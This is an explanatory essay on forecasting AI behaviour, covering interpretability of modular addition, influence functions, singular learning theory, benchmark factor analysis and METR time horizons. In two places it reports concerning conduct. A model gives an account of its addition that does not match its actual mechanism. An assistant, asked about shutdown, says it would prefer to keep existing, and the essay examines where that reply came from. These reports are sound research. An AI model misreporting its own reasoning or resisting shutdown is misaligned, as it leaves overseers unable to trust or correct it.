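Looking inside a network can show which rule it uses. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, fully worked out the method that small transformers learned for it.

With p numbers on the clock, the network's method is roughly as follows:

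1. Represent each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k sets the order in which the numbers go round the circle.
2. Combine the points for a and b to get the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network does this for several values of k and adds up the scores, so the right answer gets a clearly higher total than the others. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and checking whether the network failed as expected when they removed parts of the calculation.

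*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that very similar networks often use a different method. The method above, called the Clock, turns the hand to 8 and then 6 hours further, to 2. The Pizza method takes the point halfway along a straight line between 8 and 6 on the dial. This point lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock. The point halfway between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, which also doubles to 2. Each answer therefore matches two opposite directions, like opposite slices of a pizza.

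If Clock and Pizza networks both get every sum right, accuracy alone can't tell us which method a network uses, but their certainty should differ. The halfway point between opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9, is the centre of the dial, which has no direction. A Pizza network should therefore be less certain about pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on its circles, while a Clock network should be equally certain about all pairs.

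Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in a sequence) could switch the network abruptly from one method to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method at once. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variants. Whether two networks have learned "the same rule" therefore depends partly on how much detail we include in the rule. The abstract version may be enough to predict answers, but we need the details to predict uncertainty.

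Modular addition also shows how measuring a network's mechanism can give warning of a new ability before test scores improve. A network may memorise its training sums early, do badly on new sums for a long time, and then suddenly get them right, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the parts of the circular method throughout training. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the method alongside its memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the parts responsible appeared before the sudden improvement on new sums.

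But Nanda and colleagues knew which parts to measure only because they had already analysed a fully trained network. The same measurements could give early warning that another network is learning the same method, but they would be little help with an ability that nobody has yet seen a network acquire. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) goes further towards prediction by explaining how the circular features arise from random starting weights, though only for a two-layer network on this task.

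### What Claude does when it adds

Language models are far harder to reverse-engineer. In the earlier example of Claude adding 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers traced the sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in 2025. The model used separate pathways for the answer's size and last digit, but its explanation was that it had carried the one.

Someone who believed this explanation would mispredict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the one gets 85. A model with two pathways might also be off by exactly ten if it estimates the size poorly, but we would expect this error to depend on how good the estimate is, not on whether the sum involves carrying. The model probably learned its explanation from people's descriptions of addition and its method from being trained to get answers right, and nothing in training forced the two to agree.

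The researchers also found that Claude used part of this mechanism outside arithmetic questions. The features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 became active when Claude had to complete a journal reference, where it could work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began. Observers need to find such connections between tasks that look unrelated, because a fault in one task might show up in the other.

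However, the researchers said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation also covered only one prompt, so it didn't show how the model would handle a much longer sum. The 2024 studies of Othello and arithmetic that Vafa and colleagues cite found collections of separate heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of one coherent method. If a model adds with dozens of heuristics, understanding a few may not let us predict what it will do with numbers that those few don't cover.

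### Which examples taught the model this?

Another approach is to look for the training examples that made a particular behaviour more likely. Researchers use influence functions to estimate how the model's behaviour would change if an example were removed and the model trained again, because retraining it for every example in trillions of words would be impossible.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. If θ stands for the model's weights, f for the behaviour of interest (such as the probability of a certain reply) and L for the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example z, the influence of z on f is

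I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last term, ∇L, measures how the loss on z changes with each weight, so −∇L is the direction in which z pushes the weights. The first term, ∇f, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how strongly the other training examples hold the weights in place. An example is therefore influential if it pushes the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour and that the other examples don't resist much. Dividing I(z) by N, the number of training examples, gives the estimated effect of adding z once.

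A very simple model might have a single weight, equal to the average of its training numbers. Suppose it was trained on ten numbers with an average of 5. Its loss on a number z is half the squared difference between z and the weight, so H is 1 and the formula predicts that adding z will move the weight by (z − 5)/10. If z is 16, the predicted new weight is 6.1, while the true new average is 66/11, or 6. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes that the effect grows linearly.

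For a large network the approximation is much rougher. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, but in practice training stops early and many settings fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues explain that their version estimates a more local effect, with the weights and outputs kept close to their current values. They therefore expect it to miss major reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and grokking is a change of this kind.

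Their most interesting result is that the passages with the most influence on a reply were closer to it in meaning for a larger model. When asked whether it consented to being shut down, an AI assistant had replied that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies, and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

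The larger model had apparently drawn on the theme of wanting to survive rather than on the wording. Grosse and colleagues found the same trend in mathematics, programming and text in different languages. Studying only the small model would have given a poor idea of what the larger one would learn from a story about Hal. The researchers concluded that such replies come from imitating similar characters in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. However, they analysed the model before fine-tuning, whereas the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning.

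Influence functions mainly explain behaviour that someone has already seen, since they need a reply to start from. But they can reveal patterns that suggest a prediction. Grosse and colleagues noticed that a training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. If the order was reversed, the influence fell to almost nothing. This fits the reversal curse, which another study named the following month.

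### Do influence functions find the right examples?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small network on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that showed a particular fact or grammatical pattern. To test a fact about Paris and France, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both. If only the first network learned the fact, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method for ranking training sentences by influence should rank them highly.

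The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that were of the right kind varied widely. It reached 86 per cent for one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30 per cent for pronouns such as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts. For the pronouns, an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the sentences of the wrong kind were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for a question about "The boy hurt himself". For facts, most top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names.

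Larger models have similar problems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laura Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The study found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

The retrained networks also show how hard it is to predict what a model knows, even when we have its training data. One network was trained on Wikipedia, where 3,221 of the facts on the test had at least ten sentences mentioning both names. It learned about 660 of them. When the researchers retrained it without the supporting sentences, it still got about 400 of those 660 right. Their filter may have missed some sentences, but a network can also guess a fact from related ones, or because one answer is common. So whether a fact appears in the training data doesn't reliably show whether a small network knows it.

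Checks like this take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time to check its results by retraining.

### How data shapes structure

Singular learning theory is meant to predict which of several possible rules a network will learn from given data. Sumio Watanabe developed the mathematics over more than two decades. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the training data determine the structures that form inside a model, and that these structures determine how it behaves in new situations. If so, we should expect two models with equal scores but different internal structures to behave differently in new situations.

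The theory's main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a solution is. In general, the more freely the weights can change without affecting the loss, the lower λ is and the simpler the solution. Suppose the loss is (u + v)², where u and v are two weights. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with the lowest loss lie along a line. The settings with a loss below a small number ε form a strip around this line. The strip's area shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss were u² + v², only u = v = 0 would minimise it. The settings with a loss below ε would then form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ would be 1.

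The theory compares solutions by adding a cost for errors to a cost for complexity. After n training examples, the total for each solution is approximately

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is its average loss and the logarithm is the natural one. The solution with the lower total is more probable. This is similar to the trade-off that Marty and colleagues used to explain shortcuts, except that the cost of complexity here grows slowly with the amount of data. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is 50 higher. The simple solution will have the lower total until n reaches about 54,500, and the accurate one after that.

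A model may learn a simpler rule even when its training data clearly favour the one its developers want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that this could happen with human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that a simple rule would leave out.

However, the theory describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the model's weights, whereas real training adjusts one setting step by step and might favour different solutions. Experiments give some support for treating the two as similar. In one that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. During training, they first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorised problems, as the theory would predict.

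### Choosing a rule by changing the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to make predictions and then trained new networks to test them. The networks had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(())()". Two rules fitted all the training examples. One accepted only correctly nested strings, and the other accepted any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which Wang and Murfet left out of training and used as a test.

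They examined networks that had already learned one rule or the other, and estimated how each kind of training example would change the λ of each rule. For example, they found that adding strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end should make the nesting rule more complex. Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives no information about which rule is right, but the theory predicted that doing so would push networks towards the counting rule.

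The researchers trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 with extra strings of this kind. On the test strings, where the nesting rule gives the right answer and the counting rule gives the wrong one, the first group averaged 31 per cent accuracy and the second 0.4 per cent. All 100 networks in the second group had learned the counting rule. Another 100 networks, trained on a different kind of near miss, averaged 50 per cent.

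The researchers chose the strings before they trained the new networks, so this is better evidence for prediction than an explanation after the event would be. But the strings didn't produce the second result in the way the researchers intended. They were supposed to make the counting rule more complex, but they made both rules simpler, especially the nesting rule. The researchers suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory of small changes. They also needed to know both rules in advance and have networks that had learned each, so a developer who doesn't know what shortcuts a model might take would have nothing to measure.

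In another experiment in the paper, Wang and Murfet trained a language model with three million parameters. They varied how much weight training gave to words that repeat an earlier phrase, as when "the cat" appears twice in a passage. Language models learn to complete such repetitions using a mechanism called an induction circuit. Giving these words almost no weight prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them more weight made it form sooner.

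### From small networks to large ones

Researchers have only begun to check these ideas on larger language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, matches brackets. They found the circuit that does this by intervening on parts of the network. Then, at 154 points in training, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 parts. If the theory is right, predictions should become more sensitive to a part's weights when that part becomes more important to the task.

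The two kinds of change tended to happen together, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, although some related measures were better at picking out individual parts. Measurements like these could therefore help show when a new ability is forming without anyone having to reverse-engineer the network first, but they can't yet show what the ability is. Pythia-1B was also a weak test case, because it predicted the right closing bracket only about 60 per cent of the time.

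Ji and colleagues report that other researchers have applied the theory's methods to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The later studies of influence functions described above all used models smaller than the 52-billion-weight one from 2023. None of this work covers the best models of late 2026, and their developers keep most of the training data private.

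Some researchers doubt that such understanding is necessary, since AI has advanced quickly without it, and others doubt that it is possible for such complicated systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the first engines by trial and error, but as pressures rose and accidents became more serious, they needed thermodynamics to make engines safe. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows how late a theory can come, since steam engines had been in use for more than a century before anyone could properly explain how they turned heat into motion.

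## Do a few underlying abilities explain AI test scores?

Spearman had only the 22 schoolboys' results, and he used the correlations between them to argue for a general ability. Researchers can do the same with AI models, without studying the networks or seeing the training data. They treat each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a school subject, and they have far more models than Spearman had pupils.

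By this measure, the abilities of AI models are at least as closely related as those of people. This seems to contradict the claim that a machine's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at another.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations in a table of scores. With one factor, a model's score on test i is

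xᵢ = lᵢf + eᵢ

Here f is the model's level on the factor, which is the same for every test. The loading lᵢ is how strongly test i depends on the factor, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to that test, such as an odd answer format. If we express the scores and the factor in standard deviations, the loading is the test's correlation with the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. A loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 81 per cent. As in Spearman's theory, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

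In practice we know the correlations but not the loadings, so a program searches for loadings that would reproduce the correlations. If one factor can't reproduce them closely enough, the researcher adds another. Some correlations arise by chance, so researchers often run the same analysis on random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than those found in the random tables.

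Many studies use a related method called principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. This method has no separate term for variance specific to a single test, so some of that variance ends up in the components. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

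Neither method explains why the scores correlate. One large factor can appear because a single general ability affects every score, as Spearman proposed, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, as Thomson proposed, or because abilities help one another grow.

### One large factor among models

Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, summarises the two best-known early studies. In the first, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, and the average correlation between tests was 0.56. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as the researchers had expected with so few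 models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates and other redundant entries from the 3,862 on a public leaderboard. They tried to group the tests into broad abilities that psychologists use for people, such as reasoning and knowledge, but this grouping didn't fit the scores. A general factor behind every test, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, did fit. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

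More recent models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

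If models had a separate mathematical ability, mathematics tests should correlate much more strongly with one another than with other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found only a small difference. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

These figures are high partly because the models differ so much. Burnell and colleagues' largest model had about 1,300 times as many weights as their smallest. If psychologists tested five-year-olds and adults together, the correlations between tests would also rise, because the adults would do better at nearly everything. Differences in release date have a similar effect, since a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

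### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with results on five well-known benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. To allow for release dates, Krakauer then removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, so that the scores measured only how good a model was for its date. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent, so the general factor is not simply the result of comparing old models with new ones.

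Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall in the last period to reasoning models, which improved more at difficult mathematics and science than at other things. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it. Even if four tests were unrelated, the first component would account for about 60 per cent of the variance, on average, in a sample of four models, because so few points always lie close to some line. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90 per cent.

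Much of the paper's other evidence for specialisation follows from the arithmetic. After Krakauer removed the first component, most of the correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. The first component is close to a plain average of five scores, and deviations from an average must add up to zero, so their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and so did school mathematics with programming, which suggests two smaller groups of abilities below the general one.

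Missing results are a problem for all this research. Krakauer's full table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42 per cent of the cells have a score. The gaps aren't random, because nobody runs old models on most new benchmarks and developers can choose which results to publish.

### High correlations without a human order

Suppose four models take an arithmetic test and a physics test. Each test has five questions, numbered from 1 (easiest for people) to 5 (hardest for people).

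| Model | Arithmetic questions solved | Physics questions solved | Score on each test | What a person with that score would solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 20% | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 40% | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 60% | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor would account for all of the variance. But exactly two of the four models solve each question, so the questions that are hard for people are no harder for the models. Model B solves the physics question that people find hardest but fails the arithmetic question they find second easiest. Model D scores highest on both tests but fails the arithmetic question that people find easiest.

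"Physics predicts arithmetic" can mean that a model which beats other models at physics will probably beat them at arithmetic too. The general factor is good evidence for this. It can also mean that a model which solves a hard physics problem can do an easy sum. That depends on how abilities are related within one model. A correlation between different models' average scores can't establish it, because averaging discards which questions each model got right.

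In people, the two claims usually go together because we find things hard in much the same order, and we tend to forget that they are separate. The table exaggerates the difference for machines, since some questions are harder than others for real models too, and the order of difficulty may partly match ours.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong general factor, but also an order of difficulty that differed from people's in most of the models they compared with people. Besides analysing the 156 models, they gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They checked whether the same things were hard for the models and for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern of difficulty about as well as people match one another, with correlations of 0.72 and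 0.79. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative.

Much of the difference came from pictures. In an earlier study, people solved about 81 per cent of the pattern puzzles made of images but only about 44 per cent of those made of letters and other symbols. The models generally did better with text. In the search for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while models had a complete record of their moves but struggled to use it. The human samples were tiny, with 9 to 11 people in the new tests. The match with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers call the top two models, may mean that better models are becoming more like people in this respect, or it could be chance.

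Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They therefore want evaluators to plot a system's success rate against task difficulty. They also propose reducing this curve to one number, the spread of a system's successes along the difficulty scale, and they count a system with a smaller spread as more general. This number loses some of the information the curve was meant to provide, because a system that solves only the five easiest of ten levels has the same spread as one that solves only the five hardest.

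### Predicting a new test from old ones

The general factor is still very useful for predicting average scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used it to predict how strong models would do on a test from the results of weaker ones. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computing used to train it. But some developers use computing more efficiently than others, and many don't disclose how much they used. Ruan and colleagues instead used the model's scores on standard benchmarks, which anyone can observe.

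They started with 77 models. The first component of their benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first was close to an overall average, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The prediction then takes three steps:

1. Calculate each model's position on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃.
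2. Use the weaker models' results on the new test to fit three weights and a constant in the formula: accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).
3. Put a stronger model's components into the same formula.

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, as test scores often do when models improve. For example, if a model's components are 2, 0.5 and −0.3, the weights are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −2, the sum is 0.65 and the formula predicts an accuracy of about 66 per cent.

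Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They included tasks on which models had seemed to go suddenly from guessing to success, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The formula predicted the stronger models' accuracy well, and much better than the amount of computing used to train them did. When predicting accuracy on arithmetic tasks, they left scores on a set of school mathematics problems out of the components, because solving those problems already requires arithmetic.

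They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models. The predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet. A similar formula predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row to complete a task. That test is much weaker evidence because it held out only the best one or two models on each benchmark.

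### A common scale for benchmarks

It is hard to compare models over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and few models have taken all the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(αb(Cm − Db))

where Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty, and αb is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. This is the high jumper's bar again, except that here a bar stands for a whole benchmark.

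GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula would give them about 33 and 88 per cent. It can predict these scores even if neither model has taken the test, as long as other models have taken both that test and others on the scale. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

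For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale accounted for 81 per cent of the variance on average, but the researchers had used those same scores to build it. Predicting something outside the set was a better test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60 per cent of the models with such estimates and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the task length with an R² of 0.85. For individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median R² was 0.62.

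Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is good for estimating a model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't been tested on, but not for predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

### "Claudiness"

Ho and colleagues also looked at where their scale's predictions were wrong. The scale gives each model a single number, so it can't represent a model being stronger on some kinds of task than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

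Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to much the same data. The first component was again general, though it accounted for only about half the variance. The second gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

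This second component was only slightly larger than those in random data, so it could easily be overinterpreted. The author also filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are. But the component matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, which makes it more believable.

The post uses Claudiness to discuss two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. On tasks that no developer had worked on, only the deep world gives us reason to expect a strong model to do well. Claude's relative weakness at advanced mathematics is some evidence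 for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics. But this comparison only covers models up to 2025.

### Is the general factor only size?

Kearns argues that the general factor among models reflects differences in their size. Larger models do better on most tests, so an analysis that ignores size will find one large factor, which researchers may mistake for an ability. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

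Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tests, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following a series of swaps. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tests shared. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor.

Kearns then proposed the structured capabilities model, which includes size from the start. In simplified form it has two equations:

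f = w log n + u

x = Lf + e

In the first equation, f is a model's list of abilities, n is its number of weights, w is how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part that size doesn't explain. In the second, the abilities produce the test scores x through the loadings L, with an error e for each test. Kearns also adjusted the scores for guessing and converted them to a scale that allows for the S-shaped curve.

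The dominant factor split into three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting and reading tables. The second was strongest on tasks that need some intuition about language, such as detecting sarcasm. The third was strongest on tasks with many steps, which mostly only the largest models could do.

To compare methods, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80 per cent of models to work out how these abilities related to the missing scores, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on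 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). About 70 per cent of the structured model's lead came from a single set of questions.

The same results suggest that the general factor is more than a proxy for size. If it were only a proxy, size should predict new scores about as well as the factors do, but it did far worse. Controlling for size also lowered the average correlation between tests only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the dominant factor still split into nearly the same three factors, so the conversion seems to have mattered more than size. All three factors still increase with size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a psychologist might put a general factor above them, as Carroll did for people.

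A factor that was entirely due to model size could still be an ability. Children's vocabulary grows with age, but it is a different thing from age. Size is also becoming a worse guide to ability as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different families of models vary widely. A small new model can therefore be better than a large old one, and a scale based on test scores would show this.

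### What breaks the pattern

Specialised training is the clearest way to break the correlation between tests. The student who learned to remember 79 digits scored exceptionally well on one memory test and ordinarily on another, and developers can train a model to be similarly uneven. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Current language models all have broad training, so their specialities appear as smaller deviations from what the general factor predicts. Anyone who knows what a developer has been working on can expect the model to do somewhat better there than its average score suggests.

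Contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data, can weaken or strengthen the general factor. If one benchmark leaks, the affected models will do better on it than on others, and its correlation with the rest should fall. But if dozens of benchmarks are on the web and larger models memorise more of their training data, the leaks will raise the larger models' scores on all of them together. Krakauer notes that developers also aim for high scores on known benchmarks, which has a similar effect. A model's score on the general factor could then partly reflect how thoroughly it was prepared for the usual tests.

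Factor analysis also can't find an ability that none of the tests require. *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different selection. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one, and the blog cites this difference as a sign that the work of choosing tests for AI is unfinished.

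The pattern puzzles may test such an ability. Models' average scores across Haznitrama and colleagues' three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. For the image version of the pattern puzzles alone, the correlation was only 0.09. But scores on those puzzles had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, which also uses visual patterns. This could mean that visual reasoning is partly separate from what the standard benchmarks measure. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, and the 0.09 comes from ten, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

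Epoch AI suggests testing the deep explanation similarly, by giving many models an unusual test that hasn't leaked and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when developers keep most of its training data private. Tests where the best models do badly also tend to get more attention than those where they do as well as expected, so the published examples may make the general factor look weaker than it is.

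## Can success on a single new task be predicted?

A model's average score doesn't show which questions it will fail, so someone who wants to use it for a single task needs a forecast for that task, ideally before the model attempts it. The forecast has to use some feature of the task that affects the chance of failure, and the obvious one is how hard the task would be for a person.

### Do models fail at what people find hard?

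Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper on models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used addition problems, anagrams, science questions and other tasks, and estimated how hard people would find each one. For example, they rated a sum as harder if it involved more carrying.

The models failed more often on problems that people find harder, but none was reliable across any range of easy problems. Even GPT-4 got some very easy ones wrong while solving much harder ones. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard problems. They also gave wrong answers to many questions that older models would have avoided.

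So a user could expect more failures on harder problems, but couldn't find a level of difficulty below which it was safe to stop checking. On some tests, human difficulty doesn't help predict failures at all, as with ChatGPT on the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used. The best later models may follow the human order of difficulty more closely, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did on Haznitrama and colleagues' three tests, but there is much more evidence about software tasks.

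### How long would the task take a person?

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this leads to a forecast. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and times them, then runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

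Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls each time t doubles, and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. The symbol h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. That length is measured by the time a person needs, not the time the model takes, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

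According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report gave the best public models a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent chance on tasks of 1.5 hours. A 50 per cent chance means even odds and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of success quadruple each time a task gets eight times shorter.

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
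|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 11 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1.4 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98% |

By this curve, even a model that can do half of all 12-hour tasks will fail one in seventeen 11-minute tasks. That fits the 2024 finding about easy problems, but it is partly a result of the method, because a logistic curve never reaches 100 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

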